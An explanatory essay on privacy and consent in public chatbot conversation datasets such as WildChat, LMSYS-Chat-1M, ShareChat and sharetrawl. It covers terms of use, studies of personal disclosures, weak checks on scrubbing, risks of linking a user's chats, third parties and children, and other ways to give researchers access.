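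| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Accepted terms of use that allowed publication | Same problem |
| ShareChat and *sharetrawl* | Created a public link to a chat | The maintainers of *sharetrawl* remove chats on request |
| Provider analyses | Accepted the product's general terms | Depends on the company; OpenAI Signals leaves out deleted chats and users who opt out of training |

### Notices and terms of use

WildChat's notices were the most explicit, but anyone who wanted its free access to GPT-4 had to accept them. Users may also have been unsure who would see their words. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) points out that the data can't show whether people thought they were talking to a tool, to the company behind it, or to the researchers collecting the chats.

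Before releasing LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues tried to remove every conversation that contained personal details, but they don't mention approval from an ethics board in their paper.

When Arena, the company that now runs the site, was called LMArena, it told users that the data it shared was "always anonymous" and included no personal information, "just the conversation and votes". But a conversation can contain the user's name. Arena's *Privacy Policy* (2025) now allows it to publish users' messages and the models' replies, including personal information. The company asks people not to submit anything they wouldn't want to be public, and it takes no responsibility for copies that others make.

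This description of the risk is franker, but Arena still tells users in its *FAQ* that it de-identifies the data it shares. Someone who reads only that page may expect more protection than the policy offers.

According to LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, the site publishes data so that anyone can audit its ranking of models, which is a good reason. But the site also passes chats to the models' developers, who may use them to improve their products. Visitors have to accept both uses, even if they support only the first.

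### Public links and search engines

The people whose chats are in ShareChat created public links to them but didn't agree to take part in research. Yan and colleagues collected the linked pages with approval from an institutional review board, a committee that checks research on people. They stress that users shared the chats voluntarily and that the collection didn't bypass any logins.

This defence is reasonable when someone has posted a funny chat for strangers to read, but weaker when someone sent a link to one colleague and a web archive happened to save it. Anyone with the link could already read the page, but few people would have come across it. A dataset lets strangers search for it by subject.

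In July 2025, about 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations turned up in search engines, according to Zaruko's *The AI Privacy Comparison Every Business Needs to See*. The source is a vendor's comparison of AI products, so the number is only a rough guide. OpenAI then tagged shared chats to keep them out of search results, but copies remained in the Internet Archive. Zaruko also says that Meta AI displays chats in a public "Discover" feed, which search engines index.

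Tags that keep chats out of search results don't stop people from collecting the chats. The *sharetrawl* dataset uses links found in web archives, code repositories and forums, and 104,778 of its conversations date from 2026. Many of its records also identify the post or forum thread where the link appeared. If that leads to the user's own social media account, removing their name from the conversation does little to hide their identity.

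People can ask the maintainers to remove a conversation. The maintainers then delete it from earlier versions of the dataset as well, and researchers with access must delete their copies when notified. But users first have to discover that the dataset includes their conversation, then post its link on the dataset's discussion page, which could draw attention to the chat they want to hide.

### Company defaults

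Providers' analyses of chat logs rely on terms that people accept when they start using a product. King and colleagues' study of privacy policies found that such terms often allow training on chats by default. In September 2025, Anthropic changed its terms so that it could train on conversations with Claude unless users opted out, according to a Stanford University (2025) article on the study. Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* adds that only some companies offer such an opt-out.

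People may accept having their messages counted in a table but not used to train a model, or the reverse. In OpenAI Signals, users who opt out of training are also left out of the statistics. This gives people a way to avoid being counted, but it probably also makes the statistics less accurate for the subjects that people who value privacy care about most.

### What people disclosed in WildChat

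*Trust No Bot* was the first close study of personal disclosures in WildChat. Mireshghallah and colleagues took 5,000 English conversations, each from a different internet address. They used a commercial Microsoft detector to search for more than 20 kinds of personal detail, from names to passport numbers, and GPT-4 to check whether each conversation touched on any of a list of sensitive topics.

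The detector flagged text in more than 70% of the conversations, but most of the flags were for names of people and organizations. It could flag a story about a television character or a question about a bank's fees, so the share of users who revealed their own identity must be much lower. It flagged email and street addresses far less often, but those flags were nearly always correct, and many of the addresses belonged to real people.

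GPT-4 labeled almost 15% of conversations as touching on a sensitive subject, such as drug use or sexual preferences, that a search for names and numbers wouldn't catch. Mireshghallah and colleagues checked 20 of these labels for each topic, and 87% were correct on average. They didn't measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 missed, so the true share could be higher.

People often disclosed personal details while asking for help with something else. The detector flagged such details in 48% of translation requests and 16% of requests to edit code, probably because people pasted in whole letters and files. One piece of code included a programmer's full name and work email address.

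Ai2 had already used Presidio, another Microsoft tool, to remove personal details from the text. Presidio relies on rules and often missed details in an unusual format. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a real passport number and many access codes for online services that could let a stranger use the owner's account. They told WildChat's maintainers about the sensitive examples before publication but don't report what the maintainers did.

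Better software would catch more of these details, but some disclosures contain nothing to remove. One user asked how much cannabis to put in a glass of milk, and another felt lonely because their parents were divorcing. Fiction, by contrast, contains names that may not need removing, since the neighbour in an erotic story could be invented or real. Leaving the names in could expose someone, but removing them all would spoil the stories for research.

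### Checking the scrubbing

Yan and colleagues also used Presidio on ShareChat, then had a language model look for personal details that Presidio had missed. The model flagged 63,504 of about 1.3 million messages, or 4.9%. The researchers reviewed a sample of the flagged messages and found that only 3.7% of the flags were correct. This suggests that about 2,350 of the flagged messages (63,504 × 0.037) contained real personal details.

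Yan and colleagues conclude that their scrubbing is highly effective, but this check measures only the model's precision. They don't report checking the 1.24 million messages that the model passed as clean. If one in 200 of those still contained a personal detail, that would be about 6,200 messages. Reading a few thousand of the passed messages at random would give a much better idea of what personal details remain.

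They also dropped conversations that were mostly in languages Presidio doesn't support, because they couldn't properly remove personal information from them. But the links remain available to other researchers, so anyone can still open the original pages that are online.

### Linking one person's chats

Mireshghallah and colleagues took only one conversation per address, so their rates understate the risk to frequent users. Hicke and Tomlinson used WildChat's hashed addresses to follow the same users over time, and anyone else can do the same. If someone asks for a cover letter under their real name in May and for advice about an affair in June, the shared hash links the name to the affair, even though neither chat reveals much alone.

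If each conversation has a probability *p* of revealing who the user is, and the conversations are independent, then the chance that at least one of *n* does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that a conversation makes its user identifiable, is 2% (an invented figure). A user with one conversation then has a 2% chance of being identifiable, while a user with 50 has a 64% chance, and one identifying conversation exposes the other 49. The real increase is probably smaller, since people who are careful in one chat tend to be careful in others. Most WildChat users had only one conversation, so this risk mainly affects the heavy users who supply much of the data.

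Anyone can look through the chats without special skills. *WildVis* (2024) describes a free tool that searches WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M and can show patterns in one user's conversations. Visitors from 962 internet addresses used an early version more than 18,000 times in two months.

*Trust No Bot* doesn't establish how many users a determined stranger could identify. Mireshghallah and colleagues write that they were "able to de-identify" their most striking examples, which could mean either that they traced the people or that they masked the details. Researchers could measure the risk more safely by recruiting volunteers, removing personal details from their chats in the usual way and having another team try to identify them.

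Ai2 could reduce the risk by giving each address a new code every month. Researchers could still count users within a month, but they couldn't study how habits develop over a year.

### People who never agreed

Even a clear notice lets users consent only for themselves, not for the people they write about. In one WildChat example, a professor asked for help with a recommendation letter that described a student and included a score. In another, a user pasted a business email that named a contact and the price he had agreed to. The student and the contact had no say in whether these conversations became public, and they may never find out.

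The safeguards for children also have gaps. Users of WildChat and the original LMSYS site didn't need accounts, so the operators had no account details to show who was under 18. The user whose parents were divorcing may have been a child, but we can't tell from the message. Arena's current policy is that nobody under 18 should use the service, and it asks parents to report children's data, but parents can only do that if they know what their child typed. The child-safety filter in *sharetrawl* removes abusive material involving children, but it can leave in an ordinary chat by a twelve-year-old.

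### Copies that nobody can recall

A maintainer who deletes a conversation can't be sure of deleting every copy. A University of Massachusetts computing cluster holds a copy of Zhao and colleagues' data, downloaded in July 2024 from someone else's repost. Gupta and colleagues released the fiction they found in WildChat as a separate dataset, with a website for browsing it. These copies are useful to researchers, but someone has to repeat any correction to the original in each one.

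Copies are also used for purposes that users may not have expected. The marketing agency ROAST built its *ChatGPT Key Phrase Tool* from WildChat conversations. ROAST considers it "pretty clear" to users that Ai2 would record and use their data. WildChat's agreement allowed product development, but someone who accepted it to get free access to GPT-4 probably wasn't thinking of market research.

Models are even harder to correct because they can memorize parts of their training data. Deleting a chat from the dataset may not remove it from a model already trained on it. Ai2 trained a model called WildLlama on WildChat to predict both users' messages and the assistant's replies. There is no evidence here that WildLlama reveals private details, but a user who withdrew consent would have no simple way to check whether it does.

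### When a company changes hands

Private records can also pass to a new owner. Arena's policy lists personal information among the business assets it may transfer in a merger, sale or insolvency. People who trust a company with their chats are therefore also trusting any future owners.

A transfer would matter most on a service where people have intimate chats, such as Character.AI, since romantic role-play was common in the sessions its users donated to researchers.

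A practical reason to include such chats in a sale is that people who have spent months on a story or a relationship with a character would lose it if the buyer received only the software. But users who trusted one company with intimate chats have no say in which company receives them next.

If such a company went bankrupt, a court could protect users by requiring the buyer to ask each user's permission before taking over their chats, and to delete the chats of those who don't reply. Creditors would get less from the sale, and some users would lose stories they wanted to keep because they missed an email.

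### Whether being watched changes behaviour

Clearer notices have a disadvantage for research, because people who know they are being watched may behave differently. Yan and colleagues expect this to make users of research chatbots more careful, while Ai2 suspects that anonymity led WildChat's users to behave more freely. Mireshghallah and colleagues say some users may have used the site to hide activity from OpenAI, which could have blocked their addresses.

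WildChat has a higher rate of flagged messages than ShareChat, which fits Ai2's suspicion. But ShareChat's users could keep their worst conversations private, so the comparison doesn't show how much a notice changes any one person's behaviour.

Neither collection includes what people decided not to write. Someone who reads a notice about publication and closes the page leaves no record. People probably hold back most on confessions, health worries and requests for comfort, so a low rate of emotional conversations in a public log is weak evidence that such conversations are rare.

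An experiment could measure part of this effect without misleading anyone. All users would accept the same notice at the start, and a random half would see a reminder of it before each new chat. If the reminded group asked fewer personal questions, the difference would show how much people hold back when they have publication in mind.

Reminders could also protect people. Mireshghallah and colleagues propose software on the user's device that detects personal details and warns users before they send them. Such a warning could stop someone from publishing a passport number, but it would also make the log a less natural record. In a real product, the protection is worth that loss, because people use the product to get help, not to supply data.

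### Other ways to give researchers access

Data donation, the method Karnam and colleagues used, largely keeps observation from affecting what people write, because they hand over chats they have already written. Donors can know exactly who will read their conversations and why, and a well-designed study would let them delete some first. But the people mentioned in the chats still haven't agreed to be included, and someone with an embarrassing history is less likely to volunteer or more likely to delete the parts that matter. Donation is therefore best for studying habits that few people mind showing.

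Controlled access keeps the text available while limiting who can see it. The maintainers of *sharetrawl* approve each request by hand, and researchers must promise not to identify anyone or pass the data on. These promises deter careless use more than deliberate misuse, because the maintainers can't see what researchers do with their copies. A stronger version would keep the conversations on a secure server, where researchers could run their analyses but couldn't download the text. That would also make withdrawal possible, since there would be only one copy to change. The server would cost more to run, and its operator would have to decide fairly whom to admit.

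Outside researchers can also send their questions to a company, as Shao and colleagues did with Anthropic. No stranger reads the conversations, and the sample can cover ordinary users who would never visit a research site. But the researchers have to trust the company's labels, and the company can refuse a question it doesn't like.

An independent auditor could address the first of these problems by reading a small random sample inside the company. Suppose that a classifier flags some conversations as hostile and the auditor reads 400 of them. In the worst case, where half the flags are correct, the margin of error for the classifier's precision would be:

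1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.05

By reading 400 flagged chats, an auditor could estimate the precision to within about five percentage points. The auditor would also need to read unflagged chats to estimate recall, and many more of them if hostility is rare. Reading even several thousand chats would expose far fewer people, to far fewer readers, than publishing a million. Users should still be told in advance that an auditor might read their chats, and the auditor should be free to publish an unfavourable result.
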